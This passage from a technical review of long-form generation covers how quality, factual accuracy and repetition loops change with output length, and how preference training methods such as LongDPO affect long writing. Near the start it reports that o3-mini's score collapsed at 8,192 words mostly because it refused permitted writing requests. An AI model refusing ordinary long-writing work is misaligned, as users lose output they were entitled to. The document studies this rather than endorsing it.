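| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.48 | 9.07 | 9.01 | 8.89 |
| LongWriter-9B | 8.84 | 8.45 | 8.44 | 8.19 |
| LongWriter-8B | 7.99 | 8.05 | 6.82 | 7.51 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.16 | 8.07 | 7.40 | 6.91 |
| o3-mini | 8.69 | 8.58 | 8.23 | 4.66 |

Each score appears to rest on only about 20 responses, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little. o3-mini's score collapsed at 8,192 words mostly because of refusals. The paper lists six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, as holding or regaining their peak at 8,192 words, but its printed scores put all six between 0.2 and 0.5 below their best.

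The averages also combine scores that moved in opposite directions. Between requests for 1,024 and 8,192 words, LongWriter-9B's score for breadth and depth rose from 7.70 to 8.15, while its coherence score fell from 8.95 to 7.95. Bai and colleagues had found the same pattern when they added long training examples. GPT-4o's score for breadth and depth fell from 8.50 to 7.75, perhaps because it wrote too little to cover a subject at the requested scale.

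These columns show the length a user requested, which may be several times what the model wrote. When Zhang and colleagues compared quality with actual length instead, the two rose together in most of the 20 models, with a correlation above 0.6 in ten. This doesn't contradict the small decline in the table, because the actual lengths start at around 16 words, and an answer that short can hardly score well for depth. Most of the rise could come from the difference between a sentence and a page, so it is weak evidence about the difference between ten pages and twenty. Several open models produced responses of more than 8,192 words that scored badly, and many of these were meaningless repetition.

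### Factual errors in biographies

Ratings of a whole text can miss errors in individual statements. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people at lengths of 100 to 500 words. A language model split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia didn't support a fact, the software searched Google for it. This method agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 89% of 786 facts.

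The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The drop from 94.5% to 90.5% means that the share of unsupported facts rose from 5.5% to 9.5%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the words, a biography five times as long contains almost nine times as many errors. Here, unlike in the stories, the error rate rises as well as the total.

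Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- **Errors that lead to more errors.** An unsupported fact made another one slightly more likely immediately afterwards, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect then disappeared. The researchers also put false details in the first sentence and had the model continue. In the rest of the biography, 91.2% of facts were supported, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.
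- **The amount of text already written.** The model wrote about a person's early life and then 200 words about their career. Lengthening the first part from 100 to about 400 words changed the accuracy of the second only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **Running out of reliable facts.** The model wrote either 400 words on one topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. The total length and the mix of topics were the same across the two conditions, but accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model could change topic.

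Only the last explanation fit the results. The model seems to state its most reliable facts first and then fill the remaining space with less certain ones. Accuracy fell from 97% in the first sentence of a biography to 92% in the second, which is much of the total drop.

The main tests used only GPT-4o, and the second result covers only a few hundred words, so it can't rule out problems after 10,000. The checker may also account for part of the decline, because longer biographies include more obscure details, and a search may find no support for some that are true.

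This cause would also explain why factual errors and contradictions behave differently as text gets longer. A novelist can keep inventing details, but a biographer needs more true facts to write a longer book. A report that draws on new sources for each section may therefore stay accurate at lengths where one written from memory would not, although none of these studies tested this.

### What judges and rule-based checks miss

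GPT-4o gave its own LIFEBench responses 9.45 to 9.70 out of 10 for accuracy at every length from 1,024 words up. In the biographies, a search found no support for almost one in ten of its claims. The tasks differed, and LIFEBench includes a lot of fiction, but a judge without access to sources can't reliably catch errors it would make itself.

A judge that ignores length also can't penalise missing text. In VOLTBench, Qwen2.5-7B got the same story score for 445 words as it did with GLoBo for more than 15,000. By that score the writing was about equally good, but only the longer response came close to the length the user asked for.

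Rule-based checks detect missing text, but they can fail to separate length from quality. In another VOLTBench test, the researchers asked for 500 sections and gave 100 of them a special requirement, such as including a certain word. No model met the requirement in more than 40 of those 100. A section would count as a failure whether the model ignored the requirement or stopped before reaching that section.

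Even studies of the same fault can report very different rates. Wan and Chen's judge found roughly 6 to 12 contradictions per 10,000 words in stories by newer models, while o4-mini found fewer than 4 for every model in *Lost in Stories*. The newer models are unlikely to be that much worse. The judges probably differed in how thoroughly they checked and what they counted as a contradiction, so comparisons are useful only within a study.

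### How much current models write

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have output limits of 128,000 tokens, but models have often stopped far short of such limits. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked 26 models for 32,768 words, or roughly as many as each model's limit allowed. They discarded repetitive responses. Even in the longest tenth of the remaining responses, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length. Most of the others stopped well below their limits.

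Newer models write much more than older ones when the task is divided into parts. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) describes getting around limits on single responses by asking for a long text part by part. Essays by GPT-5 averaged 313,000 characters, or about 52,000 words, while essays by GPT-4o mini averaged 28,000 characters.

Other recent tests cover much shorter texts. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning, cut every response at 3,000 words before grading it. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and never exceeded the cap. Claude Fable 5.1 exceeded it in 39 of 50 responses, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote as many as 8,141 words. These figures show how differently current models behave around a cap, but they don't measure the most the models could write. Wan and Chen's newer models could still miss a target of 10,000 words in a single response.

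The settings used to generate text can matter as much as the model. Roush and colleagues had six newer open models write 16,000 tokens of fiction, and a judge rated each stretch of the text separately. They varied the temperature, a setting that, when raised, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. At a temperature of 1.5, quality collapsed in five of the six models under two common methods of picking tokens. The same models kept much higher scores with three other methods, which exclude more of the unlikely tokens.

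## Repetition loops in long outputs

Lowering the temperature prevents this collapse but makes repetition loops more likely. In a loop, a model writes the same or nearly the same text over and over until it reaches its length limit. The Pageshift model did this in very long runs. Loops also spoil much shorter outputs, such as lists, data files and solutions to mathematics problems.

### Why longer outputs run a higher risk

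Suppose a model has a fixed chance $p$ of entering a loop in every 1,000 tokens and never leaves a loop once it has entered one. The chance that it gets stuck within $k$ thousand tokens is $1-(1-p)^k$:

| Chance per 1,000 tokens | Within 1,000 tokens | Within 10,000 | Within 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

A fault that testers would rarely see in short answers could therefore ruin most outputs of 100,000 tokens. The calculation assumes the risk is the same for every request and every part of a text, whatever came before. In practice, some requests are much riskier than others, so the same few requests cause most of the loops, and fewer long outputs get stuck than the table shows. On the other hand, the risk may rise late in a text if the model runs out of new material.

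Each repeat of a passage makes the next one more likely, so models rarely leave a loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that the chance of repeating a passage once more is the product of the chances of its tokens. If each token's chance stayed at 95%, a model would repeat a ten-token sentence once more with a probability of 60%, and ten more times in a row with a probability of only 0.6%, so it would soon leave the loop.

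But most software doesn't let the model choose from its whole vocabulary. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 90%. If the token that continues the loop has a 95% chance, it is the only candidate, so the model is certain to choose it. Chen and Wang gave eleven small open models up to 200 copies of the same passage. With top-p at 90%, repetition was the only possible continuation by the end for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Without a cutoff, the model could always stop repeating, although the chance could be tiny.

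Models loop less often in ordinary prose than in structured text. In outputs of up to 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose and in 21% of its lists, tables and data files. Llama 3.1-8B looped in 7% of its prose and 16% of its structured text.

### Loops that are hard to detect

Software can easily detect a loop that repeats the same words exactly, but some loops change a little each time. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and the remaining 41 were all "Volans". The entry numbers kept rising, so no two lines were identical.

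A model can also get stuck correcting itself endlessly. While listing the episodes of *The Wire*, a larger Gemma model generated thousands of tokens about a single title. Each attempt ended with a rejection of the answer and a statement that the model was looping, and then another attempt began. The wording could change every time, so a detector that looks for repeated phrases would miss the loop. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping, although other researchers use the term for exact repetition.

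### How training produces loops

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied nine open reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They gave the models 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and sampled 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 words or tokens at least 20 times.

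Sampling at temperature $\tau$ makes each token's new probability proportional to $q^{1/\tau}$, where $q$ is its original probability. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

All nine models tested looped at low temperatures. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose responses it was trained on, looped in only 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

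The most informative result is that OpenThinker3 loops more often than its teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. They propose two ways such errors lead to loops.

In the first, the model avoids a step it has not learned well. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. Restating a fact is easy to learn, but the correct step depends on the problem. If the student can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, training leads it to divide the 70% among them, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most likely choice, and at temperature 0 the student makes it every time. More generally, if the teacher repeats itself with probability $p$ and the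 student can't distinguish $n$ possible steps, repetition wins whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

Pipis and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer to navigate a simple maze with five branches. The training examples moved towards the goal 70% of the time and returned to the start 30%. At temperature 0, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, while picking a branch at random would have reached it in 20%.

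The second explanation doesn't require a difficult step. The researchers trained another model on examples that chose each of the five branches equally often. The model learned slightly unequal probabilities and tended to favour the same branches each time it returned to the junction. At temperature 0, this small preference sent it down the same wrong branch repeatedly, and it reached the goal in 44% of cases. On a real problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B similarly reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake that had caused the contradiction.

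Raising the temperature helped in both mazes, but only the second model recovered fully. It reached the goal about 99% of the time and took no longer than a perfect learner. For the first maze, the researchers added some wrong turns to the training examples so that the model could learn to explore. At temperature 1, this version reached the goal 72% of the time, with paths 2.7 times as long as necessary. Similarly, loops in the real models largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 models still wrote longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because it gets the model out of a loop without teaching it the missing step.

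Changing the training examples worked better in the second maze. When the examples slightly favoured branches the walk had not yet taken, the model stopped repeating itself even at temperature 0. The researchers have not tested this on a full-sized model.

The evidence for the two explanations comes mainly from these mazes. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models after another researcher found an error in the training code. Some details changed, but the main conclusions held. Their experiments did not include long prose. In a story, inventing the next event may be the hard step and describing the room again the easy one, but that is an extrapolation from the maze results.

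Adjusting the temperature helps even less with a general decline in quality. Roush and colleagues made ten open models write 16,000 tokens by disabling the end-of-text token. At temperature 1, a judge's scores for fiction fell from about 5 out of 10 at the start to about 2.5 at the end, regardless of the method used to exclude unlikely tokens.

### How attention keeps a loop going

Errors in learning may explain how a loop starts, but not why it becomes so stable. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined models' attention weights to find out why. These models gave most of their attention to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of repeats, those repeats receive most of the attention and make another repeat more likely, and that repeat then becomes part of the recent text. When a loop began, the model's uncertainty about the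 next token fell almost to zero.

Before a loop of repeated sentences began, the model often restated the same ideas in different words, starting many sentences with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues built a monitor that looked for signs of this in the model's internal state. It caught 64% to 76% of loops before they started, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens early. But it gave a false alarm on 24% to 34% of normal outputs, which is too many for software that would interrupt the model at each alarm.

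Duan and colleagues disagree with Pipis and colleagues about how model size affects looping. On their 700 arithmetic and logic tasks, they found no significant relationship between a model's size and how often it looped. Among three versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, looping fell from 62% to 56% to 50% as size increased, but three Qwen3 models all stayed between 27% and 31%. Many of the tasks required hundreds of digits, and loops of digits were common in every kind of model. A larger model may therefore reduce some kinds of loops but not others.

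The same repeated text can also have different causes inside the model. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave an older model, Pythia-1.4B, the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences. At temperature 0, it repeated itself after 82% of them. The researchers then reproduced these loops by showing the model each repeated passage twice. In the natural loops, the model's confidence was high from the start, and many of its attention heads (the separate parts that compute attention) contributed. In the copied loops, confidence started low and then rose sharply, and some heads worked against the repetition. Attention to recent repeats therefore only partly explains why models loop.

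### Training data or trained network

Researchers have debated what causes loops since well before reasoning models. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to neural text degeneration, their term for the dull, repetitive text that models produced when decoding favoured the most likely words, and proposed top-p sampling as a remedy. In the same year, Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeats. According to Pipis and colleagues, loops became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, then returned with reasoning models, whose training examples often backtrack and restate earlier steps.

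Some researchers think models repeat themselves because their training data is repetitive. In 2023, Li, Lan and colleagues trained GPT-2 on texts sorted by how repetitive they were, and found that more repetitive training text produced more repetitive output. They supported a causal link by blocking the model's attention to repeated words during training. Other researchers attribute repetition to the trained network, especially attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current text and predict whatever followed it.

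Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. The test began with two random tokens and had the model add the likeliest next token, based only on the last two, again and again. The score is the share of 96 starting pairs that ended with one token repeating forever. Several models had trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, which allows comparisons between models of similar size:

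| Model | Starts that ended in one repeated token |
|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 45.8% |
| RWKV-4-430M | 1.0% |
| Mamba-370M | 1.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 43.2% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5.2% |

The training text can't fully explain these differences. Larger GPT-Neo models usually reached a line break, as the Pythia models did, but then continued with other text instead of repeating it. A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile with most duplicates removed scored 42.7%, close to the original's 45.8%. However, its training went through part of that smaller dataset twice, which put some repetition back.

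Vera Zúñiga says this comparison can't refute an experiment that changed the training data. The models also differed in their training schedules and vocabularies, and two tokens are far less context than a model normally has. In a companion study, the score fell to zero in four of six models when they were given the last 16 tokens.

The two accounts are compatible, since a network can learn to copy from repetitive data and still differ from other networks in how readily it does so. The OpenThinker3 results support this view. The smaller student looped more than the larger one, although both learned from the same teacher.

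### Penalties and their side effects

The simplest remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared, whether the repetition is a loop or normal reuse. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 E4B to write a long Rust program, and a strong penalty of 1.30 corrupted at least 20 of 30 programs. Because the model had already used the correct command `writeln!`, it invented `writable!`. The penalty also changed "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". A milder penalty of 1.15 did no such damage to the programs, and a larger Gemma model handled both penalties.

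A more selective method called DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend an exact copy of earlier text. If the copy is already $M$ tokens long, the default penalty is

$$0.8 \times 1.75^{\,M-2} \qquad \text{for } M \geq 2$$

DRY subtracts a penalty from the raw score of any token that would continue a repeated sequence. If the model has just copied three tokens from earlier in the text, the penalty divides the odds of copying the next one by about 4. After seven copied tokens, it divides them by about half a million. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that DRY roughly halved the loop rate in models with 70 and 120 billion parameters, with no loss on general knowledge or school mathematics.

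Chen and Wang found larger losses in smaller models, where DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 points. Mathematical working often repeats the same expressions, and DRY treats these as the start of a loop. DRY also misses some real loops. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of repeated tokens after a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so the penalty stays small when a loop consists of short lines. All 199 loops that DRY failed to stop in their tests had at most seven tokens between such marks.

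An alternative penalty counts how many times the same continuation has already followed the same 24 tokens. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 looped until the length limit with ordinary settings, 150 with DRY and one with the new penalty. Accuracy on mathematics returned to normal. However, both methods interfere when a user asks for exact repetition. DRY cut the success rate on such requests from over 90% to about 10%, and the new penalty recovered only about half of the loss on a stricter test. Both methods could also disrupt a poem with a refrain or a contract with standard clauses.

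### Changing neurons and the attention cache

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the loops from the model. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, reversing the output of a single neuron eliminated all 13 loops in 128 test responses. But the researchers had used those responses to choose the neuron. On 96 new responses, the edit reduced loops only from 6 to 4, fixing five and causing three new ones.

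Other edits worked better. Switching off three neurons in Gemma 4 E4B cut loops on new responses from 18 to 2 out of 96. In the two largest models, however, the benefit disappeared when the researchers allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. These are the results for 48 responses from each version:

| | Detected loops | Endless self-correction | Finished normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
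| Gemma 4 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

Both edits reduced exact repetition, so a loop detector alone would have scored them as improvements, but even fewer responses finished. One likely reason is that the models lacked the facts needed for the lists, which no edit against repetition can supply.

Another approach deletes repeated text from the cache, where software stores information about earlier tokens so that the model's attention can use it without recomputing it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this once a loop is under way. It keeps the beginning of the prompt, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text from outside the loop. On prompts designed to cause loops in structured output, the loop rate fell from 100% to 1.3% for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.7% for Llama 3.2-1B.

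This is also some of the best evidence for the attention account, since hiding the repeats usually ended the loop. Deleting parts of the cache whether or not the model was looping still left a loop rate of 80%. But the tests used two very small models and a limit of 2,500 tokens, and the scores for these prompts measured repetition and length, not correctness. LoopGuard can also miss a model that repeats its points in new words.

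### Training against loops

Developers can also use preference pairs to train a model to avoid loops. In final token preference optimisation (FTPO), each pair differs by a single token at the point where one of the model's own loops began. The rejected token is the one that started the loop, and the preferred tokens are other plausible tokens from the model's predictions at that point. *Jais 3* (2026) applied this method to all six models in its Arabic-centred family, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters.

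Lazaridis and colleagues tested FTPO on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 prompts that often caused loops. Looping responses fell from 181 to 0, but 113 of those 181 responses still ran to the length limit without finishing. With longer training, there were 23 to 26 loops, and scores were sharply lower on six of seven tests of general ability. On Gemma 4 E4B, where the method produced only about a tenth as many training pairs, it fixed four loops and caused four others.

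Preference training for other purposes can make loops more common. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes models trained with DPO to stop agreeing too readily with users in conversations about autism therapy. The models became more prone to loops, and at the point where a good response should end, they gave the end-of-text token a much lower probability than the SFT model did.

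## LongWriter-DPO and LongDPO: preference pairs for long writing

Developers can also use preference training to improve long writing directly. Suri's I-ORPO, an early attempt, paired the same text with two different requests, so the model never compared a better text with a worse one. LongWriter-9B-DPO (2024) and LongDPO (2025) trained on competing texts that the model had written. In LongWriter-9B-DPO, each label covered a whole response, while in LongDPO it covered at most about 1,400 words.

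### Four samples and a length target

Bai and colleagues trained LongWriter-9B with DPO on about 50,000 pairs from GLM-4's ordinary chat data and 4,000 new pairs for long writing. To make a new pair, they had LongWriter-9B write four responses to one instruction. They scored each response for quality and combined that score with LongWriter's length score, which is 100 at the requested length and falls as the response gets longer or shorter than that. They used the response with the highest combined score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

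The quality score followed the method of *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which trained a reward model on 221,866 human comparisons. To reduce length bias, *ChatGLM-RLHF* grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group between pairs the longer answer had won and pairs it had lost. This removes most of the incentive to score length itself. But the answers averaged only 268 tokens, so if Bai and colleagues used the same reward model, it had little training on texts of several thousand words.

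Here is an invented example with a request for 6,000 words. Bai and colleagues don't give the weights of the two scores, so the last column is a plain average.

| Response | Words | Quality | Length score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 84 | 50 | 67 |
| B | 5,000 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| C | 9,000 | 82 | 83.3 | 82.7 |
| D | 12,000 | 86 | 66.7 | 76.3 |

B wins, although two of the others are longer. The pair trains the model to write less if the randomly drawn rejected response is C or D, and to write more if it is A. Had the user asked for 12,000 words, the same four texts would have scored 42, 55, 82.7 and 93, and D would have won. The pairs therefore reward closeness to the target rather than length itself, though they slightly favour long responses because the formula penalises short ones more.

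B also has the lowest quality of the four, so this pair would train the model towards the weakest writing. B wins because the length scores vary much more than the quality scores. How often the weakest response won in the real data depends on the weights.

### Gains from the whole-text pairs

Across all requests, DPO raised the length score from 78.6 to 82.6 and the quality score from 82.3 to 85.4. The table breaks this down by requested length:

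| Requested words (average) | Words before DPO | Words after | Length score before | After | Quality before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 (294) | 326 | 317 | 83.9 | 82.5 | 86.2 | 88.2 |
| 500–2,000 (894) | 1,112 | 1,005 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| 2,000–4,000 (2,477) | 3,371 | 2,972 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| Over 4,000 (8,000) | 7,528 | 8,598 | 80.3 | 90.3 | 77.3 | 81.6 |

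DPO can have the unwanted effect of lengthening responses, but here they grew only in the top length range. In the other three ranges, where LongWriter-9B had been writing too much, they became shorter. Choosing preference pairs for closeness to a target length should produce this pattern.

The evidence for the quality gain is weaker. On the English half of the benchmark, quality fell from 83.5 to 83.1 overall and from 77.4 to 75.7 on requests for more than 4,000 words. The Chinese half must therefore have gained about 6.6 points. Bai and colleagues describe the English trends as similar, but only the length trend is.

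Human annotators preferred the DPO model to the SFT model in 58% of cases, which on 120 requests would be about 70 wins to 50. The study included no model trained on the 50,000 chat pairs alone, so we can't tell how much the 4,000 long pairs contributed. The chat pairs may well explain the better quality on short requests, but are less likely to have caused the ten-point rise in length score on the longest requests.

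### What one label tells a model about 10,000 words

In DPO, a text's score is the sum of its tokens' log-probability ratios. Each update therefore pushes up the probability of every token in the preferred text and pushes down that of every token in the rejected text, giving each token the same weight regardless of how good its chapter is.

A simple model shows how much this blurs the signal. Suppose two texts have $n$ sections each, with $n$ odd. In each position, either text is equally likely to have the better section, independently of the others, and the rater picks the text with more of the better sections. A given section decides the outcome only if the others are tied. Otherwise, it agrees with the label half the time. The chance that the winning text has the better version of that section is therefore

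$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}$$

where the last factor counts the ways the other sections can tie.

| Sections per text | Sections the label gets right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 11 | 62% |
| 21 | 59% |

For a 10,000-word text in eleven sections, a whole-text label trains the model in the wrong direction on 38% of the sections. These errors partly cancel over many pairs, so whole-text labels can still work, but they need more data. They have one advantage: a rater who has read the whole text can penalise a contradiction between sections 2 and 9.

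*TokenRatio* (2026) describes the same difficulty in assigning credit within long responses. Its method estimates preferences for individual tokens from ordinary whole-response pairs, so it needs no extra labels.

### How LongDPO builds its pairs

Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, instead judged the text while the model was writing it. They started with LongWriter-8B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B (here LongWriter-Qwen), both already trained on LongWriter's long examples, and took 2,500 instructions from WildChat.

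For each instruction, the model writes four openings of up to 2,048 tokens. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rates each from 1 to 5 on seven principles, including accuracy, logical consistency, varied information with little repetition, and reading experience. The best opening that passes a consistency check becomes the preferred step, and one of the other three, chosen at random, becomes the rejected step. The model then writes four continuations of the preferred opening, and the process repeats to a depth of four steps.

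The search method is Monte Carlo tree search, which balances extending the best text so far against trying alternatives. It ranks each candidate $i$ by

$$U_i = v_i + \alpha\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_i}{1+n_i}}$$

where $v_i$ is the candidate's average reward, $n_i$ the number of times the search has visited it, $N_i$ the number of visits to the step before it, and $\alpha$ the weight given to exploring. Take $\alpha = 1$ and eight visits to the previous step. A candidate with a reward of 3.8 and five visits gets 4.56, while one with a reward of 3.5 and a single visit gets 5.17, so the search tries the less explored one. When it reaches the end of a branch, it uses the rewards there to update the values of the earlier steps.

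The consistency check compares new text with a memory of facts from earlier steps. After each chosen step, the 70B model lists the factual statements in it and discards any that conflict with its own knowledge, and the rest go into the memory. The software splits each new candidate into 128-word chunks and finds those that resemble a stored fact, and the 70B model checks whether they contradict it. If the first step gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, a continuation that gives 1935 should fail, even if it is well written. The design suits reports better than fiction, because a statement that is true only in an invented world may never enter the memory.

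When even the best of the four candidate steps has an average score of 2.5 or less, the 70B model compares it with candidates that scored higher on some principle and suggests improvements. The smaller model then rewrites the step with up to three of these suggestions in its prompt, and the new version becomes the preferred step in the pair.

LongDPO applies the usual DPO loss to single steps. The request plus the text chosen so far replaces the prompt $x$, and the preferred and rejected continuations replace $y_w$ and $y_l$. The earlier text is only context, so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes it. Ping and colleagues mixed these pairs with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ordinary preference pairs, and used standard DPO on the UltraFeedback data.

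### Results on long writing and general tasks

As a baseline, Ping and colleagues trained the same models with whole-text DPO, pairing the best of four complete responses with a randomly chosen rejected response. The first three columns below come from the English half of LongWriter's benchmark. The last two show the share of subtasks completed at two output lengths on the LongGenBench that tests complex instructions.

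| | Length score, over 4,000 words | Quality, over 4,000 words | Quality, all lengths | Completed, 16,000 tokens | Completed, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B | 80.8 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 46.0% | 34.5% |
| With whole-text DPO | 81.1 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| With LongDPO | 88.3 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 69.4% | 68.4% |
| LongWriter-Qwen | 58.7 | 78.1 | 85.1 | 98.9% | 58.7% |
| With whole-text DPO | 60.9 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 96.0% | 82.2% |
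| With LongDPO | 71.1 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 98.5% | 85.0% |

LongDPO beat whole-text DPO in every column, but on LongGenBench either kind of preference training produced most of the large gains. The quality scores for the longest texts appear to be averages over only 12 requests, because the scores for each criterion differ by multiples of 2.08 points, as averages of 12 ratings on a five-point scale would. If so, LongDPO's 4.2-point lead over whole-text DPO with LongWriter-8B amounts to a total of one extra rating point per text across the six criteria. LongWriter-8B scored 85.4 on coherence with LongDPO and 77.1 with whole-text DPO, but LongWriter-Qwen scored 83.3 with both.

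The length gains are harder to explain, because the 70B judge was instructed to ignore length and nothing in the pairs directly rewarded hitting a target length. The whole-text baseline also left out the length score that Bai and colleagues used, and including it might have closed part of the gap.

The models kept their general abilities under LongDPO. LongWriter-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 57.7 to 61.3, and both models' MMLU scores rose slightly. With whole-text DPO, LongWriter-Qwen's MMLU score appeared to fall from 74.16 to 63.67, but the paper prints the same 63.67 for LongWriter-8B with LongDPO, so the Qwen figure may be a copying error. LongWriter-Qwen's drop from 45.3 to 39.3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, does suggest that whole-text DPO did some damage.

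Three annotators preferred LongDPO's texts to the original models' in 62% of comparisons on consistency and 65% on diversity. They agreed with each other 58% to 65% of the time, whereas random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about half the time. They didn't compare LongDPO with whole-text DPO, so their verdicts aren't evidence about the value of step-level labels.

### Which parts of LongDPO helped

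Quality improved most with outside critiques. Tree search without critiques raised LongWriter-Qwen's average quality score only from 85.08 to 85.12. Adding the small model's own critiques raised it to 87.2, and using the 70B model's critiques instead raised it to 88.4. For LongWriter-8B, the corresponding scores were 86.3, 87.0 and 88.2. Part of LongDPO's gain may therefore come from a stronger model's advice, which whole-text training could also use.

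The step-level loss seems to have helped less than the better preference pairs. When Ping and colleagues trained on the same data with ordinary DPO, the completion rate at 16,000 tokens was 67.9% for LongWriter-8B and 97.4% for LongWriter-Qwen, 1.5 and 1.1 points below LongDPO.

LongDPO tested the memory on benchmarks in which a model checks whether a source supports a claim. LongWriter-Qwen averaged 73.7 when the search that produced its training pairs used the memory, and 72.3 when it didn't. These benchmarks measure fact-checking, so they don't show whether the memory reduced contradictions in the model's own long texts.

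Neither whole-text DPO nor LongDPO could replace long SFT examples. Qwen2.5-14B, which had not been trained on LongWriter's data, scored 19.6 for length on requests above 4,000 words. Its score was 18.3 after whole-text DPO and 21.5 after LongDPO. The preferred text in each pair is one the model produced, so if all of the model's samples are short, the preferred one is short too.

### The cost and limits of step labels

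Suppose the search follows a single path through four steps. The model writes 16 candidates of 2,048 tokens, the same amount of text as four complete responses of 8,192 tokens. But the judge makes 16 assessments instead of four, and because it rereads the earlier text each time, it processes about 82,000 tokens of writing instead of 33,000. Extra branches, fact checks, critiques and rewrites add more work, and the judge is about nine times the size of the model being trained.

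LongDPO's four steps of 2,048 tokens produce at most about 5,400 words, so its pairs never covered the second half of a 10,000-word text. Any improvement in that half has to carry over from training on earlier passages. In one LongGenBench diary, the character had to visit a farmers' market every five weeks from week 10. LongWriter-8B's version included the visit in week 10 but had him at a botanical garden in week 15, while the LongDPO version got both weeks right. This is encouraging, but it is only one example.

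A judge that rates each step as it appears can also undervalue a passage that matters only later. For example, it may prefer a lively scene that has no bearing on the later plot to a quiet one that plants a clue. LongDPO's search passes later rewards back to earlier steps, but it covers only four steps. *SuperWriter* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) later used tree search to pass a judgement of the finished text back to each stage of planning, writing and revision. *R2-Write* (2026), which trains models to reflect on their drafts and revise them, found that adding rewards for the writing process improved the results.

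## The 2023 experiment that rewarded length alone

LongWriter-DPO trained a model to come close to a requested length. Most preference training sets no length target, but responses grow anyway. Several research teams had noticed this by 2023 and mostly dismissed it as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from added length. On one of their three datasets, nearly all of the improvement did.

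### Three datasets and a 7-billion-parameter model

The main experiments all used Llama-7B, an early open model. For each dataset, the team trained a reward model on preference pairs, then used it to train a language model that had already gone through SFT. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning method at the time, with the KL penalty described earlier.

| | Task | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Average answer |
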